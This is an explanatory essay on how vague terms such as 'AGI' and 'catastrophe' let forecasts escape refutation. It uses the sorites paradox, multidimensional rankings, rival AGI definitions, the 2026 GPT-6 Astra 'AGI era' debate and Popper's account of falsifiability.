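# Vague Terms and Shifting Thresholds in Claims About AGI, Catastrophe and Disempowerment

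## What makes a term vague

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Textbook examples are "tall", "heap", "bald" and "child". A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres is not, but for some of the heights in between, measuring him can't settle the question. Vague words do little harm in ordinary speech but cause more trouble in high-stakes claims, including several in the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters predict "AGI by 2030", meaning artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. Others warn that AI "will cause a catastrophe", or that it will bring about the "disempowerment" of humanity, a loss of people's power to steer their own affairs. None of these terms has an agreed boundary, so two people can agree on every fact about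 what happened and still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

### Borderline cases

A thought experiment in Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, illustrates what makes a term vague. Suppose someone has measured every male undergraduate at a university and put the heights in a table. Students above 220 cm are tall and students below 150 cm are not, but nobody knows how to classify some of those in between, even with the full table. Now suppose someone wants to know which students meet the basketball team's height rule, but doesn't know whether the rule is 183 cm or 184 cm. That person lacks a piece of information that the coach could supply, whereas nobody can supply a fact that would settle which of the in-between students are tall.

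The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A boy is a relative borderline case of "obese" if people cannot tell by looking at him but calculating his body mass index may settle the question. He is an absolute borderline case if the doubt would survive every possible method of inquiry. In a 1902 dictionary entry, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of doubt to speakers' unsettled habits of language, though epistemicists attribute it to ignorance. The same distinction applies to disputes about AI. If two observers disagree about a system because neither has tested it properly, more testing will help. If they have run every test they can think of and still disagree over whether the system is AGI, the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the term.

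Having borderline cases is not quite enough to make a word vague. In *Concepts without boundaries* (1990), Mark Sainsbury gave the example of an artificial word, "child*", which applies to everyone under sixteen and to nobody of eighteen or over, and whose definition leaves out the years between. Seventeen-year-olds are borderline cases, but the word is not vague, because the borderline zone has sharp edges. Ordinary vague words have no such edges. Twilight lies on the border between day and night, and nobody can say exactly when twilight begins either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though a few think it is an illusion. Defining vagueness by borderline cases works well enough for claims about AI, as long as one remembers that the borderline zone has no sharp edges either.

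### Ambiguity, generality, context and uncertainty

In everyday talk "vague" covers almost any failure to be specific. Four of those failures are different problems with different cures.

An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may itself be vague or precise. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026) counts vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, because a vague word also has many possible interpretations, though they lie close together: "tall" might mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry separates the two, because both meanings of "bat" definitely belong to the word, whereas a cut-off at 185 cm is only an acceptable way of making "tall" more precise. Separating them is more useful here, because a speaker can remove ambiguity by saying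 which meaning he intends, but he can't remove vagueness that way. Someone who declares that by "child" he means anyone under eighteen has adopted a special use of the word, and others may decline to follow him. "AGI" can be both ambiguous and vague. If people use it for different abilities, they can say which ability they mean, but they will still have to say how much of it is enough.

A general term covers many different things, with no doubt about which things it covers. "Aunt" applies to both a mother's sister and a father's sister, without specifying which. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. A forecast that an AI system will cause at least one death somewhere next year is general in this sense. It leaves the place and manner open, but that does not make it vague.

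Context can change what a word refers to without changing its meaning. "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A toddler of 100 cm may be tall while a man of 160 cm is not, and "frontier model" refers to different AI systems in 2023 and in 2026. Vagueness is distinct from this kind of context-dependence, because some students in Mahtani's table of undergraduates are still borderline cases after she has fixed the context.

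Vagueness differs from uncertainty about a precise claim. Nobody may know today whether more than 50 people will die in a given disaster, but a count will settle it afterwards. In Égré's example, counting Mary's siblings settles whether she has 11 of them but may not settle whether she has many. With "AI will cause a catastrophe", people are uncertain about what will happen and also unsettled about what would count as a catastrophe, and only the uncertainty shrinks as events unfold. The difference between precise and vague terms is a matter of degree, since Mahtani finds terms free of all vagueness only in logic and perhaps mathematics, and even "die" has doubtful cases. But disputes over whether a toll was 49 or 51 are rare, while a dispute over whether 60 deaths make a catastrophe is easy to imagine.

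Vague claims still carry information. On Égré's account, learning that someone is taller than 173 cm rules out every height below that, while learning that someone is tall rules out no height completely but makes greater heights more probable. In the same way, a listener who trusts a forecaster learns something from "AGI by 2030", but not which observations would show the forecaster to be wrong.

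### The task ladder

An invented example, the task ladder, makes the problem easier to handle. It uses a random sample of 1,000 tasks from the jobs people do for pay, such as drafting a lease, reading an X-ray or planning a delivery route. An AI system's rung on the ladder is the number of these tasks, from 0 to 1,000, that it does at least as well as a typical professional in the relevant job. The ladder's numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual test.

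Suppose that everyone agrees to apply "AGI" by this count alone. They still need a threshold, the point on a scale at which a term starts to apply. Three people might choose as follows:

- On the loose reading, AGI is a system that does at least 500 of the tasks.
- On the middle reading, it must do at least 800.
- On the strict reading, it must do at least 950.

A reading of a vague term, which philosophers also call a precisification, draws a sharp boundary for it. A reading is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the settled use of the word. In Mahtani's example, "tall" for male undergraduates could admissibly start at 177.2 cm or 177.3 cm, but not at 100 cm, because a man of that height is obviously not tall. A reading of "AGI" that started at five tasks would be inadmissible for the same reason. The loose, middle and strict readings are examples of a great many possible ones,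 and their thresholds of 500, 800 and 950 tasks have no special significance.

A system on rung 300 is AGI on none of the three readings, one on rung 700 is AGI only on the loose reading, and one on rung 970 is AGI on all three. If the best system at the end of 2030 is on rung 700, someone using the loose reading will report that the forecast "AGI by 2030" came true, and someone using the strict reading will report that it failed, though neither is mistaken about the system.

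### The sorites argument

It is tempting to reply that the word must have a correct threshold and that the three readers should go and look for it. An ancient puzzle shows why that is harder than it sounds. A sorites argument goes by many tiny, seemingly harmless steps from a clear case of a term to an absurd application of it. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for heap, and historians usually credit the first version to Eubulides of Miletus, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. On the task ladder the argument runs like this:

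1. Starting premise: a system that does none of the tasks is not AGI.
2. Step premise: for any number n below 1,000, if a system that does n tasks is not AGI, then neither is a system that does n + 1.
3. Conclusion: a system that does all 1,000 tasks is not AGI.

Applying the step premise repeatedly leads from the premises to the conclusion. Rung 0 is not AGI, so rung 1 is not AGI, so rung 2 is not AGI, and after a thousand steps it follows that the top rung is not AGI.

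The starting premise looks true because a system that can do no one's job is clearly not AGI. Rejecting the premise means applying "AGI" to a machine with none of the abilities on the ladder, and the term would then no longer rule out any system.

The step premise looks true because one task in a thousand is such a small difference. If two systems match on every task except that one of them can also reconcile a hotel's petty cash, it would be strange to call only that one AGI. Mahtani calls premises of this kind "tolerance principles", since they express the idea that a vague word tolerates small differences. But if rung 0 is not AGI and rung 1,000 is, anyone who rejects the step premise must accept a sharp boundary between two adjacent rungs, perhaps 731 and 732, where the lower is not AGI and the higher is. People who use the word have never agreed on such a boundary, and it is hard to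 see what else could have fixed one.

There is still good reason to think the step premise is false. The logician George Boolos pointed out, in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, that a premise of this form also implies absurd claims about distant cases. On the ladder, it implies that if a system that does nothing is not AGI, then neither is a system that does everything, which nobody believes. The puzzle remains because denying the premise implies a sharp boundary, which most people do not believe in either.

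Accepting the conclusion that no machine could be AGI, whatever it did, does not solve the problem, because the same reasoning also works in reverse. If a system that does all 1,000 tasks is AGI, and taking away a single task cannot make the difference, then a system that does none of them is also AGI. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can therefore prove both that every system is AGI and that none is.

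The remaining option is to reject the argument's logic. The argument uses one basic inference, from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", and anyone who rejects it here has to explain why it is safe once but unsafe a thousand times in a row. The main theories of vagueness differ partly in which of these difficulties their defenders accept. Epistemicists accept a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, supervaluationists call a claim true only if it is true on every admissible reading, and others appeal to degrees of truth or to boundaries that move with context.

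The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry lists three conditions for a sorites argument: the values must lie on a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end but not at the other. Someone who thinks that paid work has little to do with intelligence will deny that the ladder meets the first condition. That is a reasonable objection to the ladder, but the same argument can be made on whatever scale the objector prefers, so long as its steps are small.

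The entry also describes a spoken version, the "forced march", in which a questioner takes a person along the series and demands to know at every rung whether that system is AGI. The person has to change answers somewhere, and will have no better reason for changing there than one rung earlier. Rung 10 and rung 990 still differ enormously, so a word that separates them is useful even if nobody can say where the change occurs.

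### One scale or several

When a term is vague along a single scale, people can make it precise enough for a given purpose by picking a number. Suppose that "catastrophe" depended only on the number of deaths. One person might set the threshold at 1,000 deaths and another at 10,000. Both choices are somewhat arbitrary, but the two people would disagree only about events with death tolls in that range. They can then agree on resolution criteria, the written rules for later judging a forecast, a bet or a contract clause true or false. These rules would name a threshold, a date and a source for the death count.

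Most of the words in dispute depend on several things at once. A person might judge a candidate for AGI by its breadth (how many kinds of task it can do), its reliability (how often it gets the same task right) and its autonomy (how long it can work without help). *Multidimensional Vagueness* (2018), a conference abstract, raises questions about the word "healthy" that also apply here, such as whether one factor can overrule all the others, whether some weigh more than others, and whether the weights are the same in every context. Even "heap" has more than one dimension, because grains spread over a football field do not make a heap however many there are. The task ladder has a single scale only because it was defined that way. In a real test, someone would have to decide which jobs to sample, who counts as a typical professional, and how many attempts a system gets.

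D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explain why terms with several dimensions are hard to make precise. If a term depends only on how many tasks a system can do, the cut-off is vague, but a system that can do 800 tasks clearly ranks above one that can do 799. When a term depends on several dimensions, the ranking itself can be vague. They discuss adjectives such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", and think that nouns probably behave the same way.

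| System | Breadth | Reliability | Autonomy | Total if breadth counts for half | Total if reliability counts for half | Total if autonomy counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 60 |

Each total gives one dimension half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Each system ranks first under one weighting and last under another. If the pass mark for AGI is 65, exactly one system passes under each weighting, and it is a different system each time. People who agree on all nine scores and on the pass mark can therefore still disagree about which system is AGI if they weight the dimensions differently.

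Ranking one system above another if it wins on two of the three dimensions avoids weights, but it puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, so there is no ranking on which to place a threshold. Ranking a system above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one avoids such cycles, but it leaves every pair in the table unranked.

These failures are instances of a general result that D'Ambrosio and Hedden borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one, by treating each dimension as a voter. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options and we know only how each voter orders them, no method of combining the orders meets four reasonable conditions: it always gives a consistent ranking, places one option above another if everyone prefers it, ranks any two options without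 regard to the others, and never lets one voter decide everything. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that for most adjectives we need scores whose sizes we can compare, as in the table, and not only the order on each dimension. We can then calculate weighted totals, but there are infinitely many possible sets of weights, and ordinary usage rules out some of them without singling out one.

When each of two people is healthier in some respect, some philosophers say that neither is healthier overall, rather than that it is vague which one is. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards vagueness, though their framework allows for both views. The choice makes little difference to a forecaster, because a threshold means nothing without a single ranking, and neither view provides one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also note that people rarely combine very high verbal intelligence with very poor spatial reasoning.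 The worst conflicts between dimensions may therefore seldom arise when we compare people, but we can't assume the same of machines.

Resolution criteria can still force an answer by setting a separate minimum for each dimension, such as 950 tasks, 99 per cent reliability and a full week of work without help. Such a rule is sharp and anyone can apply it, but it rejects a system that does all 1,000 tasks, works alone for a year and gets 98.9 per cent of its answers right. Someone who lost a bet on that system would argue that the rule did not test for AGI.

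## What people mean by AGI

People who say "AGI" count different things, and some don't count tasks at all, so the assumption behind the task ladder, that everyone counts the same tasks, is false. The meanings differ partly because a handful of researchers chose the term to describe an ambition, and companies later adopted it as a business goal.

### How the term spread

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about automated military industry and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed until around 2005, when he pointed it out in an online discussion. The researchers who made the term popular arrived at it separately. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, they began planning a book in 2001. By then people were using "AI" for chess programs, spam filters and the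 voice guides in shopping centres, and the group wanted a name for the field's original aim, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. They rejected "Real AI", and "Synthetic Intelligence" satisfied nobody. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list, and the group adopted it in 2002. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

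Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book, recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s risked being taken for a crank. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the people in this circle expected machines to one day match and then surpass humans, and that Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". They used "general" to contrast with programs that did one thing.

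OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then put the term into its charter, and other technology companies adopted it with less care. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition of AGI, and that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They argue that most definitions suit the economic interests of the people who offer them. Their argument helps explain why the companies have had little reason to agree on a definition. It doesn't show that any of the definitions is wrong, because a definition can be clear and useful even if its author profits from it.

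### Five families of meaning

Most commercial talk of AGI is about economic output. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Hanna and Bender, reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the task ladder is a simplified version of the same idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives the main arguments for and against this approach. In its favour, it measures what most people care about, which is what happens to work. The objection is that a system can replace workers because it is cheap, without thinking as well as they do, and can equal people at activities that have no labour market. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply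 than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although both descriptions sound like "AGI" in the economic sense.

Other people define AGI by breadth and level of performance. "Levels of AGI", a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates separately how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. At the time of publication, it placed the leading language models at "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI. It judged that the next level, "Competent", which no public system had reached, came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. Readers who want to use the framework to decide whether a system is AGI still have to choose which level counts.

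A third group requires AGI to have a cognitive profile like a human's. A team of thirty-three authors defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult on everything in a standard psychological model of human abilities. The systems they tested in 2025 were very strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. Under this definition, exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for a poor memory, though it might under the charter's definition if employers paid enough for the mathematics.

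François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence, because a system can perform well on tasks its makers prepared it for. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills for tasks it was not prepared for. His critics reply that the puzzles may measure only a talent for that type of puzzle. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, similarly tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better.

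The least demanding meaning is generality alone. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas treats skill and generality as separate, so the first large language models count as general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman skill. Developers trained those models only to predict the next word of a text, but doing that well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the models turned out to do many things that nobody had trained them for. One objection is that people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess, so mastering language should not bring general ability with it. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in large language models. If he is right about what AGI means,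 the forecast "AGI by 2030" had already come true by 2023.

He also says that many people now use "AGI" to mean a conscious machine, or a machine well beyond any human, which he would call superintelligence. Neither use fits any of the five families.

### One claim under rival definitions

Aguilera Briones tested one claim against several of these definitions. The claim, written to represent a common line of argument, was that current generative systems (those of 2023 to 2025) are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts published definitions by what each one counts, and four of the resulting families match those above. Instead of generality alone, it has a looser family in which AGI means outperforming people at many tasks. It also includes the position of those who refuse to set a threshold.

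| What the definition counts | Was the claim true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Doing better than people at many tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | The person making the claim chooses the tasks |
| Economic output | Undecided | The claim came with no evidence about replacing workers |
| Breadth and level | No | The systems were at "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Human cognitive profile | No | Long-term memory was far too weak |
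| Efficiency of learning | No | The best 2025 contest entry solved 24 per cent of puzzles that people find easy |
| Nothing, because no threshold is acceptable | No answer | Its supporters think the choice of threshold is a choice of values |

Aguilera Briones argues that much of the claim's appeal comes from mixing two definitions. The phrase "well-educated adult" recalls the demanding psychological test, in which a system must match the whole profile, but the claim requires only success on many separate tasks. Aguilera Briones says it is fair to reply that the demanding tests set the wrong standard, but that this is an argument for choosing one definition over another and people should make it openly.

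The same person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and judged the results, and no independent rater has repeated the exercise. The evidence is also dated, because the 24 per cent score was on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that a new model had scored 95 per cent on it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this model. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the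 term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

He was more explicit in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hasn't worked out that way. He expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. A survey could test this prediction, because it is about how people use a word. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, similarly reads the "AGI era" remark as a historical claim about the start of a period, much as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones.

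On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already said so in March, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. On an earnings call in late August, he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That claim is odd under any of the senses above, since early researchers would have called a system that is general only for certain tasks narrow AI.

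The strongest single piece of evidence for Brockman came from ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test. It consists of small game-like environments with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two main results, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize attributes the gap to the software that connects the model to the games. In the standard set-up, which is used for every company's models and produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. In the other, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but with the setting at maximum in both cases the gap is almost as wide,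 62.7 against 98.6 per cent.

With the more generous software and reasoning at maximum, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. It called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also thinks that a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

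The model's scores on other tests vary widely. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which it files under professional work. That was still the highest AutomationBench score in the comparison, and the next best was 31.4 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Readers who use the charter's definition of AGI will pay more attention to AutomationBench, while those who care about learning in unfamiliar settings will look at ARC-AGI-3.

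The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage said that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid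 flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalised and checked it.

Others were more sceptical. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what. Two weeks after the launch, Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By Huxiu's count, three OpenAI executives gave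 three different accounts of how close the company was to AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Meanings, boundaries and facts

Some of these people could agree on everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas requires an open-ended range of abilities, while Walsh requires all human ones. One can therefore say that AGI came years ago and the other that it has not come, without either being wrong about what a machine can do. Their disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the term and ends once each says which meaning he intends.

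Two people who both accept the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because its terms are vague. "Most" work might mean 501 tasks in 1,000, or a good deal more. "Outperform" is also unclear when a system succeeds only some of the time. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate is acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80 per cent. People who require different success rates will judge Astra differently, and further measurement of Astra will not settle which rate the charter requires.

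Other disputes are about facts. Nobody has measured the share of all paid work that Astra does better than people, and a score on one professional benchmark is weak evidence about it. Walsh's challenge is also factual, since anyone with access to the model and a few eight-year-olds could test it. Even published figures can change. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed numbers, including a hallucination rate (the frequency of made-up statements) that went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back again.

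Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are correct, but the people who quote them disagree about which set-up is fair. Defenders of the higher score can argue that human players don't lose their train of thought between moves, so the extra software gave Astra only what people already have. Defenders of the lower one can argue that a general system shouldn't need its maker's own software to keep track of a game. Chollet's definition, learning as efficiently as a human, doesn't settle whether the software that holds a system's memory is part of the system.

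It helps to agree on a meaning first, then collect the facts, then see whether any disagreement is left. In September 2026 most people began with the scores. Huxiu's article concludes that Astra is not AGI because, if it had crossed the threshold, the argument would have stopped. That inference works only for people who share a meaning, since a clear case would leave them little to argue about. Walsh and Agüera y Arcas use the term in different senses, so they could go on contradicting each other about a system that was clearly AGI in one of them.

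### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that disputes over the correct use of some concepts, mostly from politics, art and morality, never end, even when the people disputing are competent and not confused. He called such concepts "essentially contested". They praise as well as describe, so calling a government democratic, for example, partly commends it. If AGI is one of these concepts, neither more test results nor a better definition will end the argument over what counts as AGI.

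Aguilera Briones finds a partial fit with Gallie's criteria. "Intelligence" is a term of praise with several components, and people revise their use of it when new cases come up. Rival parties know that others use the word differently and use this to their advantage. The September episode fits the resulting prediction fairly well, since a near-perfect score on a respected test brought no agreement. But Gallie also required the parties to recognise a common exemplar, a model case whose legacy they all dispute, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one.

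The human mind is the obvious candidate for a shared example behind definitions of AGI. Every definition that Aguilera Briones scored sets its standard by comparison with people, whether workers, well-educated adults or ordinary puzzle-solvers. However, Goertzel regards the human level as arbitrary, and Bach wants a system that learns much better than we do. Both treat people as one point on the scale, so it is hard to see them as competing with Walsh over who is truest to a shared example.

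A simpler reason to doubt that AGI is a truly contested concept is that much of the quarrel would disappear if people used separate words. Agüera y Arcas already uses "superintelligence" for what he thinks others mean by "AGI", and the economic and learning-based definitions could go by different names without loss to science. Separate words shouldn't settle a dispute over a truly contested concept, because each side thinks it has the correct account of the one thing that matters and won't give up the word. Some people might still fight over "AGI", but often because money or regulation depends on the word, and that can change. For example, Brockman was relaxed about the word's meaning once OpenAI's contract no longer depended on it.

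Evidence could also settle more of the argument about AGI than Gallie's label suggests. A system that did all 1,000 tasks, matched an educated adult on every ability and learned new skills as quickly as people do would satisfy all five families. The remaining objectors would be those who require consciousness or something well beyond human ability. "Intelligence" may well be essentially contested, but the case for "AGI" is weaker because so many people use the term for different things and could say what they mean.

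## How a sliding term protects a claim from refutation

If a forecaster makes a claim about "AGI" without defining the term, and the outcome satisfies some acceptable definitions but not others, he can then choose a definition that makes the claim true. He need not be lying, and may sincerely believe he meant that definition all along.

A sliding term can protect a claim even when people agree about the facts. Aguilera Briones recalls that when a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a leading model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted.

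### Choosing a reading afterwards

Suppose that, some years before a deadline, an enthusiast gives "AGI by then" a probability of 90 per cent and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. At the deadline the best system is on rung 700 of the task ladder, so it is AGI on the loose reading (500 tasks) but not on the middle or strict one (800 and 950). Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

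| Reading | AGI by the deadline? | Enthusiast's score | Sceptic's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the loose reading | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Both use the middle reading | No | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Both use the strict reading | No | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Each picks afterwards | Yes for one, no for the other | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose two forecasters give the same vaguely worded claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each is scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so that lower is better. If they share a reading of the claim, one scores 0.81 and the other 0.01, for a total of 0.82 whichever reading they share. If each instead picks a favorable reading afterwards, both score 0.01 and the total falls to 0.02, although neither has forecast any better.

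A long run of such scores would be suspicious. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 90 per cent forecasts come true nine times in ten, averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on them, nine times the score of these two. Choosing the reading afterwards also favours confident forecasters. A cautious colleague who said 50 per cent gets 0.25 on every reading, far worse than either the enthusiast or the sceptic.

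The enthusiast and the sceptic may both have earned their scores of 0.01 fairly, if the enthusiast meant the loose reading from the start and the sceptic meant the strict one. In that case both made good forecasts, but of different events, and they may never have disagreed about how far machines would get. An outsider can't tell whether they chose their readings afterwards unless they wrote them down beforehand.

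### Older accounts of the manoeuvre

In the lecture *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) distinguished science from pseudo-science by arguing that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Astrologers avoided this risk by wording their prophecies loosely enough to explain away any failure, which Popper called "a typical soothsayer's trick".

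According to Popper, some of Marx's early predictions were precise enough to test, and they failed, but his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called this a "conventionalist stratagem". He said it is always possible, but it destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status. With a vague term, the stratagem is harder to notice because the speaker can reinterpret the claim without changing its wording.

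Popper also held that a theory is better the more it forbids, and on the task ladder we can count what each claim forbids. If the loose and strict readings mark the limits of reasonable use, "AGI by the deadline" rules out only a best system on rungs 0 to 499, which is 500 of the 1,001 rungs. "No AGI by the deadline" rules out only rungs 950 to 1,000, which is 51. Neither claim can be refuted on the 450 rungs in between. These counts don't show how likely each rung is, but they do show that a vague term can protect a sceptic's claim as easily as an enthusiast's. If both had adopted the middle reading, the enthusiast would have ruled out 800 rungs and the sceptic the other 201.

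The philosopher Antony Flew described a speaker who narrows a word to save a generalisation. In the version that Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* quotes, a Scot reads about a sex attacker in Sidcup, in England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about something even worse in Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. Fallacy Files explains that this change makes his claim true but less informative. "All swans are white" is a false claim about birds, but "all true swans are white" shows only how the speaker uses "swan". Someone who predicts that AGI will double economic growth within a year can make the same move. If a system passes every test he had accepted and growth doesn't change, he can say that it wasn't true AGI.

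Narrowing a word's meaning is sometimes legitimate. Love of All Wisdom (2014), a philosophy blog, gives the example of a person who says that all fish breathe through gills, hears that whales don't, and replies that whales aren't truly fish. The reply is sound because biologists have many reasons to class whales as mammals apart from the claim about gills, whereas the Scot has no reason to exclude the man from Aberdeen except that he contradicts the generalisation. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, likewise argues that context can make the move legitimate, for instance when people are discussing how to classify something. It also matters whether the speaker gives the reason before or after the counterexample appears. ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI after its near-perfect score, but it had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would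 not be proof of AGI.

A speaker can also keep two versions of a claim in use. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to a medieval castle with a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant land, the bailey. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the tower when attacked, and returned once the attackers had left. In an argument, the speaker makes the exciting claim he wants to hold, the bailey, and when challenged retreats to a duller one he can defend, the motte.

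In one test, Shackel takes passages in which Michel Foucault makes dramatic statements about truth and replaces the word "truth" with Foucault's own explanation of it, a system of procedures for producing statements. The passages are then no longer dramatic. The same test can be applied to "AGI is close, and governments must prepare for the end of paid work". If the speaker, when pressed, says that AGI is a system that does 500 of the 1,000 tasks, the sentence becomes a warning that governments must prepare for the end of paid work because machines will soon be able to do half of it. That may still be worth saying, but it needs a further argument about the other half.

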